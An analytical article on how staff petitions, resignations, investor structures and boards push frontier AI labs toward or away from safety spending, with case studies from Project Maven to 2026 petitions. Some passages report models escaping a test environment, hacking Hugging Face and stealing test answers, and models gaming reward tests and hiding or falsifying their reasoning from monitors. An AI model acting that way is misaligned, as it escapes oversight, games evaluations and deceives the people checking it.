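# How employees, investors and boards push AI labs toward or away from safety spending

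## Who can press a lab to spend on safety, and how

Frontier labs are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which has belonged since February 2026 to his rocket company, SpaceX. Each lab's managers decide how much effort goes into keeping its models from causing harm through misuse, error or loss of human control.

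Governments regulate part of AI development. But according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides on corporate governance, the companies themselves make the most consequential choices: what to train, how much to test, when to release a model and to whom. Three groups are well placed to influence those choices. Employees build the models, investors fund them, and directors oversee the chief executive. Each group can press for more safety or for less.

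Safety spending here means whatever a lab gives up for safety. That includes money, as well as computing power and researchers' time that could have gone into a better product. It also includes delaying training, and withholding a model or offering it only to selected customers. A lab that finishes a model in March and releases it in May, after two months of tests, gives up two months of sales even if the testing costs almost nothing.

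Against this, a lab weighs the value of being first, or among the first, with much more capable AI. Nobody can measure that value directly, but the stock market gives a rough idea of it. Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. When it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the offer price of $83 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it still owed to staff and others (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Some of that valuation reflects the business Anthropic already has, but much of it must be a bet on what comes next. The bigger that bet is, the more each week of delay costs the lab.

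### Why the evidence is mostly about conduct

Labs publish very little that would let outsiders compare safety budgets from year to year, which would be the natural way to study safety spending. The fullest recent disclosure is Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware used that filing in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) to put the company's computing and infrastructure bill at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and, by the outlet's estimate, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Safety research is presumably part of the second figure, but Anthropic runs its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split, so an outsider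 cannot work out the safety share.

Other companies disclose less. Meta's entire statement of AI risk to its investors for 2025 was one sentence, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*. The paper finds more substantial material in voluntary reports. Alphabet, for instance, has published yearly updates on its AI principles since 2019. Chief executives must certify the annual accounts but not these reports.

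Even a published safety budget would be hard to interpret. Engineers who stop a model from leaking customers' data make it both safer and easier to sell, so an accountant could record their salaries as safety spending or as product spending.

The remaining evidence is a lab's conduct: training it delayed, models it held back, and pledges it kept or broke. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for its products was still rising. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) quotes a pledge that chief executive Dario Amodei made on the day of the listing, to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an earlier post by the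 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reads the company's filing a little differently, as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow the field's progress only as part of an industry-wide effort. The two positions are compatible, because a company can wait for its own tests to finish and still decline to slow down for everyone's sake. Amodei's pledge will become better evidence when keeping it requires a sacrifice from Anthropic.

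A lab's conduct is also biased evidence of whether pressure works. Companies announce their delays and choose the reasons they give. When staff object and a model ships on schedule anyway, outsiders may never hear about the objection, so the public record probably overstates how often pressure works.

### Voice and exit

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for pressure from inside an organisation. He asked what people do when a firm, party or state that they belong to or depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Customers can change brands or complain, employees can resign or argue, and shareholders can sell or vote against management.

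Exit is simple for the person who leaves, but managers learn little from it because they can see that people have left without knowing why. People who use voice give reasons, but managers can ignore them. The two work best together, since managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could plausibly leave. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, makes people stay longer than they otherwise would, which gives voice time to work. Hirschman also saw that when exit is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation loses its most insistent critics. At a frontier lab, a wave of resignations over safety could therefore leave behind a staff less inclined to object.

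Staff can use either tool for or against caution. In OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, which Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, they used both at once and overpowered a board whose job was to protect the company's mission. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of candour. Three days later nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe. By 22 November Altman was back, and only one of the directors who had been on the board when it dismissed him remained. How far the conflict concerned safety in the first place is still disputed.

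### What staff, investors and directors control

Employees control their labour, and there are few of them. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, and by the company's own figures, which thezvi quotes, each supported more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue. Employees also control knowledge that directors and investors mostly lack, such as what the tests found and how long the testers had. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, OpenAI's safety team asked for more time to probe the model GPT-4o for dangerous behaviour, and the company overrode the request in order to launch ahead of a competitor. The request later became material for the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*. Employees can also speak publicly, and their word carries weight with journalists, legislators and prospective recruits because employees have seen the work up close.

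Labs pay employees partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), so a decision that lowers the company's value also lowers employees' wealth. Employees usually come to own this equity in stages, a process called vesting. On a common schedule, a quarter vests after one year and the rest vests monthly over the next three, and employees who leave early forfeit whatever hasn't vested. A stock-market listing adds a lock-up, a period in which existing holders may not sell. Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders, though The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Employees who have already sold enough to live on can object or quit at much lower personal risk.

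Investors control capital and, to varying degrees, votes. They have a great deal of control in an ordinary start-up. As Fan and Nguyen describe it, venture capital firms take board seats along with preferred shares, a class of stock with extra rights, and use the board to influence who runs the company and what its budget contains. Safety spending has to come out of that budget. Some frontier labs have deliberately weakened this arrangement. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold shares without a general vote, and the public's shares carry one vote each against a founders' block fixed at 50.1% of the total. In Hirschman's terms, its public investors have exit but very little voice. They can sell, which lowers the share price, makes raising more money more expensive and reduces the wealth of every employee who holds stock.

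Shareholders who are outvoted can still raise an issue years before anyone acts on it. Activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them for years. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times article *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. There is little reason to credit the activists with that settlement.

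Boards hold the most direct power, since they can normally appoint and dismiss the chief executive. They may also be able to stop a release, by instructing the chief executive or through a committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. SpaceX is the exception. Only holders of its Class B shares can remove Musk from his posts, Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk controls those votes.

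### What the law asks of directors

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to make decisions carefully and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, courts have added a duty of oversight. A board must maintain some system for monitoring the risks most critical to the business, and it breaches the duty if it does not try to do so. The duty requires directors to pay attention to these risks, so directors who study an alarming safety report carefully and then approve the release have probably met it.

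A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run, and the company warns investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit reported in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The PBC form permits directors to accept such losses but does not oblige them to accept any particular one. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* makes this its central point about legal form, arguing that a charter determines who has discretion over safety but not how they use it. Directors of an ordinary corporation also have considerable discretion, because they can usually defend safety spending as protecting the firm's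 long-run value. The PBC form should therefore matter most where safety would cost shareholders money they will never get back.

Since the form leaves so much open, it matters who picks the people with the discretion. The five labs differ widely on this.

| Lab | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation |
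| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed on Nasdaq | A trust without a financial stake elects four of seven; the founders' 50.1% vote decides the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; the founders' shares carry ten votes each |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed Texas corporation | In practice Elon Musk |

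The OpenAI Foundation owns only about 26% of OpenAI, slightly less than Microsoft does, so its control comes almost entirely from its right to choose directors. Musk's power comes from his share of the votes, which SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) put at about 82.4% after the company's listing, enough to elect the whole board. xAI itself was a public benefit corporation under Nevada law for roughly a year before it gave up that status in 2024.

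### A test of influence

Suppose that staff sign a petition and their lab postpones a model two months later. Four questions help to decide whether the petition caused the delay. Did the change follow the pressure? Do documents or participants link the two? Did the lab give up much to make the change? Would another cause explain it just as well?

The test includes a question about cost because companies under criticism can offer inexpensive measures, such as a new committee or a statement of principles. A lab that gives up sales or computing power has done something it had a reason to avoid. The question about order is the easiest to answer, but managers sometimes act early to head off a protest they see coming. A strict reading of the test will miss these cases, because the pressure worked before anyone visibly applied it.

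An invented lab called Northfield plans to release a model on 1 May. On 3 March, 300 of its researchers sign an internal petition for eight weeks of testing by outsiders. On 20 April, Northfield delays the release by six weeks, to 12 June, and hires an outside testing firm. The petition came before the decision, so it could have influenced it. There is also direct evidence that it did, because a memo from the April meeting lists the petition among the reasons for the delay, and a manager who was in the room later confirms this. The delay also looks costly, because a rival launches in May and wins two of Northfield's large customers.

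It then emerges that Northfield could not have served the model without a shipment of chips that was due only on 5 June. The late chips account for five of the six weeks of delay and for the lost customers. The petition's organisers can claim credit for the outside testers and one week of delay, a real result but much smaller than the one they announced. If the chips had arrived on time, the same memo and witness would have supported a claim to all six weeks.

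## Petitions, open letters and dissent among staff

### Project Maven

The best-known staff protest over AI took place at Google in 2018. Google had agreed to help the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within a week the company published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

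There is good evidence that the staff influenced the decision. Their letter came first, and Greene connected the two when she told employees, as Gizmodo reported at the time, that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Critical press coverage could also explain the decision, but reporters got much of their material from employees. How much Google gave up is harder to measure. The contract was tiny compared with the company's revenue of more than $100 billion a year, although managers had hoped it would lead to much larger military deals. The result didn't last, as Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

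Haydn Belfield, then at the University of Cambridge, tried to explain successes of this kind in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He reviewed six years of activism by AI researchers and engineers aimed at their employers, colleagues and governments. He treated them partly as an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share knowledge and broad aims and whose advice policymakers seek, and partly as workers, whose bargaining power depends on how hard they are to replace. Belfield concluded that their successes had rested on a coherent shared culture and on companies' demand for scarce talent. He thought the prospects for further activism were uncertain because either could weaken.

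### How a petition puts pressure on an employer

A petition can change what employees know about one another's views. If 400 of a lab's 1,000 researchers think a planned release is reckless, but each believes that hardly anyone agrees, they may all keep quiet and so reinforce one another's mistake. A petition with 400 signatures shows them how many colleagues agree. It also creates what game theorists call common knowledge, because the signers know that the others object and know that the others know this too. That makes it much easier to plan a next step together. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing a petition in July 2026, in a comment that appears in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

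Signing is also safer when more people sign. If an employer is prepared to dismiss three people over a petition, each signer has a one-in-four chance of losing their job when there are 12 signers, and a one-in-400 chance when there are 1,200. With 1,200 signers, the employer will also struggle to explain why it chose those three.

Signing a petition feels safer when many others have signed, so the first names are the hardest to get. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much the final count can depend on them. Suppose that one of 100 employees will sign unprompted, another once one person has signed, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up signing. If the employee who was waiting for one signature waits for two instead, the petition stops at a single name, although opinion among the staff has hardly changed. A short list is therefore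 poor evidence that few people agree, and organisers have good reason to collect names privately before publishing.

Outsiders also learn from the list of signatories. Confidentiality agreements stop employees from describing most of what they see at work, as current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). But an engineer can sign a statement of alarm without revealing any test results, and a legislator can infer from the signature that people close to the work find it alarming.

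Managers may see a petition as a list of people who could leave. The OpenAI staff who wrote to their board in November 2023 made that threat explicitly, while most petitioners only imply it. The threat gives them leverage because replacements are scarce. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, a lab will want to negotiate whether or not the law requires it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, adds that labs fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Wiblin is arguing for more such pressure, so his favourable view of its record calls for some caution, but the mechanism is plausible.

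The effect of a petition depends on what the signers ask for. If they ask their employer for more testing, managers must either refuse or accept the delay. If they ask the government to act, managers can agree without changing the safety budget. Managers may even welcome the request, because rules that bind every lab would keep competitors from undercutting them. Their agreement also weakens the implied threat that signers might resign in protest, because once the chief executive has signed, a signature no longer identifies the employees who might leave.

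### The 2026 letter on military use

During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, so doing what the letter asked could have cost them that business.

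The letter at least came while the companies could still act on it, but there is no good evidence that either turned down military work because of it. If one had insisted on limits like Anthropic's, the signers would have deserved only part of the credit, because Anthropic's public refusal had already made those limits a national issue.

### What the signers of Pacing the Frontier asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) recounted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models stole the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own work.

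On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating the work of AI researchers and engineers, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, they wrote, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. They therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

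The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify a tool, deadline or budget. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

The letter's brevity let people with quite different views sign. Several explained their views in comments that thezvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposed any stop. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, whereas his colleague Jason Wolfe wanted to start domestically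 by making labs disclose more about their training and their internal use of models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also found that the signers did not agree on what the tools should be.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the drafters had softened the danger. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of test environments or to the replacement of humanity, and each reader could pick the meaning that suited them. thezvi thought the drafters were right to be ambiguous, because fewer people would have signed a plainer statement. Both seem correct. The vague wording probably brought in more names, but because of it nobody can cite the total as the number of lab employees who want AI development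 to slow down.

### Who signed, and how their employers responded

According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, the organisers circulated the text among staff before publishing it and had support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August, and the total later reached 1,386.

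| Employer | Signers on the first day | Estimated share of staff | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the petition |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the aim of building pacing tools |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Restated its general commitment to safety |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Declined to comment |

The shares come from Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes. They are rough because Trask divided slightly later counts of signers by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. For Google he used about 10,000 staff, roughly the size of its AI lab, but the signers included people from Google's cloud business and other divisions. The true share of Google's workforce is far smaller. thezvi also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

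Senior people were heavily over-represented among the signers. Anthropic's signers included Amodei and four other co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* also listed Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, who warned in his comment that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

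The signers also included recruiters, sales staff and a content producer, who may know little more about the dangers than an attentive newspaper reader. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267, or nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may simply value their privacy, but the number is striking because the petition asked nothing of their employers and several of their bosses had signed it.

Outsiders could probably learn the most from the signatures at Meta. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) contrasted the petition with the views of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He had just argued in the Wall Street Journal that a few institutions should not control superintelligence, and had expressed surprise at how much doom there was in the debate. His chief scientist and 61 colleagues still signed. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their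 chief executive, which helps explain why so many did and makes the high share of signatories there weaker evidence of dissent.

Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work. The petition cannot have caused this position, which predates it, so the company's endorsement was not a concession to its staff either.

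OpenAI's case is more interesting because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had long favoured moving fast. On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports him as also saying that day that OpenAI helped to shape the petition's language, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), published three days later, reports him as saying that OpenAI researchers did. If the company had a hand in the drafting, the petition was partly OpenAI's own lobbying, but if a few researchers acted on their own initiative, it looks more like staff pressure that management chose to join.

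Altman also wanted the government to hold the tools and decide whether to use them. That is a respectable position, since a choice that affects everyone arguably belongs to elected officials, but it also leaves OpenAI free to keep its own pace until they decide. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) attributed his change of position to the escape of OpenAI's models, a simpler explanation than the petition. OpenAI had already stopped training the model involved when the signers went public, so they cannot claim credit for that pause.

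### What followed the petition

Politicians took up the petition quickly. On 4 August, US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules, though he also cited the hacking incidents as a reason to act. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws instead asked the labs themselves to agree on a framework for pacing, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

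Their version would have been a much harder test of the companies' endorsements, because a framework among the labs would commit each of them to limits on its own work. Schulman had written beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing similar mechanisms without waiting for the government.

The petition itself cost the labs almost nothing, and the Hugging Face incident explains most of the shift in their language at least as well as the petition does. The petition's clearest effect was on what people outside the labs believed. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more hopeful that governments and companies would slow down in time, and he attributed this largely to the petition, along with other evidence from the previous two months. Legislators who had heard such warnings mainly from academics and campaigners could now cite the labs' own chief scientists.

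Employees who believe that no lab can slow down alone can also organise across companies. Astral Codex Ten's essay describes how this might work. American law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, and the essay suggests that many safety questions qualify, including the staffing of safety teams and the prospect that AI will automate researchers' own jobs. Suppose OpenAI's managers order staff to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company tried to build it, and a promise to strike would undercut the managers' argument.

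Employees who strike over a safety issue unrelated to their working conditions lose their legal protection against dismissal. The essay argues that labs can hardly risk firing dozens of researchers at once. It also predicts that regulators will be more lenient towards deals between unions than deals between competing companies. This prediction is the weakest part of the plan, because American courts protect union agreements most when they cover pay and conditions, and a pact to hold back a product goes well beyond those. A group called the Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff is already helping employees who want to organise.

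### Doubts about unreleased models

By autumn, the dissatisfaction was aimed more directly at the labs' own managers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2 October 2026) described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies, and International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) described researchers who wanted a bigger say on safety.

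The most serious account came on 24 November from the news site Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, developers check models by reading the step-by-step reasoning the models write out, and the most advanced models had sometimes hidden that reasoning or produced a misleading version of it.

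The staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at the labs were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell only products built with their help. Withholding models from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because one of the models involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

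Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point in reply, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but described no delay that had already happened. Neither reply addresses worried staff's most direct accusation, that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks and might put profits first.

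Mills's sources were anonymous, which probably let them say things that few employees would say under their own names, but readers can't judge how much each source knew. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates and places some of them outside the two companies, so well under two dozen of them may be employees. Even two dozen would be about one in 650 of the two companies' combined staff, and people who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Some may have had other motives, since claiming that a model is too powerful to release also makes the company that built it look good, and Anthropic had listed its shares five days earlier.

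Other outlets soon carried the story, including Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, and Daily Sabah. Both relied on Mills's reporting, so they add no independent confirmation. Statements that people had already made under their own names are better support. In September, for example, Anthropic's alignment lead publicly quoted a warning from Amodei that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

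The November report is weak evidence that staff influenced either company. OpenAI had already adopted its new requirements when Mills asked for comment, and she cites no document or witness connecting those requirements, or Anthropic's delay, to staff objections. The summer's security incidents would explain both measures equally well.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of frontier-lab staff showing how common these doubts are, so the "many employees" in Mills's report could be fifty people or five thousand. The largest surveys of AI researchers, such as Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, sampled people who had published at academic conferences, whatever their employer. An anonymous poll of everyone at one lab, with a published response rate, would be far more informative than another petition.

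## Resignations, dismissals and the price of speaking out

Employees who sign a petition usually keep their jobs. Those who resign in protest give up a salary and often a large amount of equity, so outsiders have more reason to believe them. A resignation can also embarrass a lab and put off recruits. The drawback, which Hirschman described, is that the lab then makes every later decision without an insistent critic.

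Suppose that 30 members of a 100-person team regularly push for more caution, and 15 of them resign. The remaining 15 make up about 18% of the team, down from 30%. To form a majority, they now have to win over 28 of their 70 other colleagues, whereas the original 30 needed only 21. Even if the company replaces everyone who resigned and 30% of the new hires are safety-minded, the share recovers only to about 20%. It could also keep falling. *openai exodus*, a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that a company could drive out its safety-minded staff and then struggle to attract others like them.

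The resignations would make up for the influence lost inside the team if they persuaded 11 of the 70 others, because cautious members would then be 26 of the remaining 85, slightly over 30%. They could also make up for it outside the team, by influencing a legislator or a customer. How much influence a person gives up by leaving depends on the job. One engineer among 5,000 loses very little, while the head of a safety team loses a say over hiring, testing and computing power.

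### Anthropic's founders and Jan Leike

The most consequential departures from OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's direction and wanted to put more weight on safety. Leaving gave them control over a whole lab's safety decisions, which they would have been unlikely to get by staying. But it also added a strong competitor, so someone who thinks the race between labs is the main danger could reasonably believe that founding Anthropic made AI less safe.

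Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both announced their departures on 14 May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Three days later Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed the team that week and moved its members elsewhere. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two the company had reportedly dismissed. Ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, had contributed to a Superalignment announcement five months earlier, and three of them remained.

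Within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work. The field kept his skills, but OpenAI lost a senior advocate for safety.

His complaint about computing power concerned one of the few safety budgets that a frontier lab has ever quantified. When OpenAI launched the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of its computing power over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. The original wording, however, covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Under that wording, a lab with 100,000 chips in mid-2023 would have owed the team 20,000. If the lab had 800,000 chips by 2027, those 20,000 would be only 2.5% of the total.

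OpenAI apparently didn't deliver even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never came close to getting its 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. That summer a group of U.S. senators asked Altman whether the company still planned to honour the commitment. He replied publicly that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This promise was much easier to keep, because company-wide safety efforts can include the safeguards a company needs to sell its products. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept either promise.

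### How OpenAI tied equity to silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later found the 2026 petition encouraging, was a governance researcher at OpenAI until April 2024. He wrote that he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He also said he had given up equity to remain free to criticise OpenAI.

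On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper explained in Vox why he had faced that choice. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from mentioning the agreement. If they refused, they could lose vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. As further leverage, OpenAI could exclude former employees from the equity sales it organised. Because the company was private, these sales were the main way for staff to turn their equity into cash.

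An employee with $2 million in vested equity stood to lose all of it for saying publicly that the company had rushed its tests. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents that contained such clauses and had Altman's signature on them. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from alerting the authorities.

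OpenAI's retreat is among the easiest changes in this history to trace to a cause. It came within days of Piper's reporting, which relied on former employees, and no security incident or product launch explains it as well. OpenAI spent no money on the change and kept its confidentiality rules, but it lost real leverage over its former staff.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protection centres on illegal conduct, so it misses many risks that no law yet covers.

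They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat's *more openai researchers slam company on safety* sets out:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
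- Companies would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last of these is the most demanding for a company, because it lets an employee decide whether the proper channels have failed. A lab could reasonably worry that a mistaken employee would publish details useful to competitors or hackers. The signers answered that a company can avoid this by building channels that work.

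Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers called OpenAI reckless without giving much detail. That criticism is fair, although the confidentiality agreements the signers were protesting stopped them from giving more. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan still cited the warnings when they wrote to Altman about the company's conduct.

### Resignations in 2026

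Several AI lab employees resigned publicly in early 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter that warned the world was in peril and described how hard it had been to let values govern actions. He named no decision that he wanted reversed. In the same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the New York Times that she had quit over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. The departures received wide press coverage, but there is no good evidence that any of them changed the policy in question.

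Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

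Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He pointed out that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, which answers the common suspicion that such warnings are marketing. Leaving so early also meant he had less to lose than a colleague with years of vested shares and friendships at the company.

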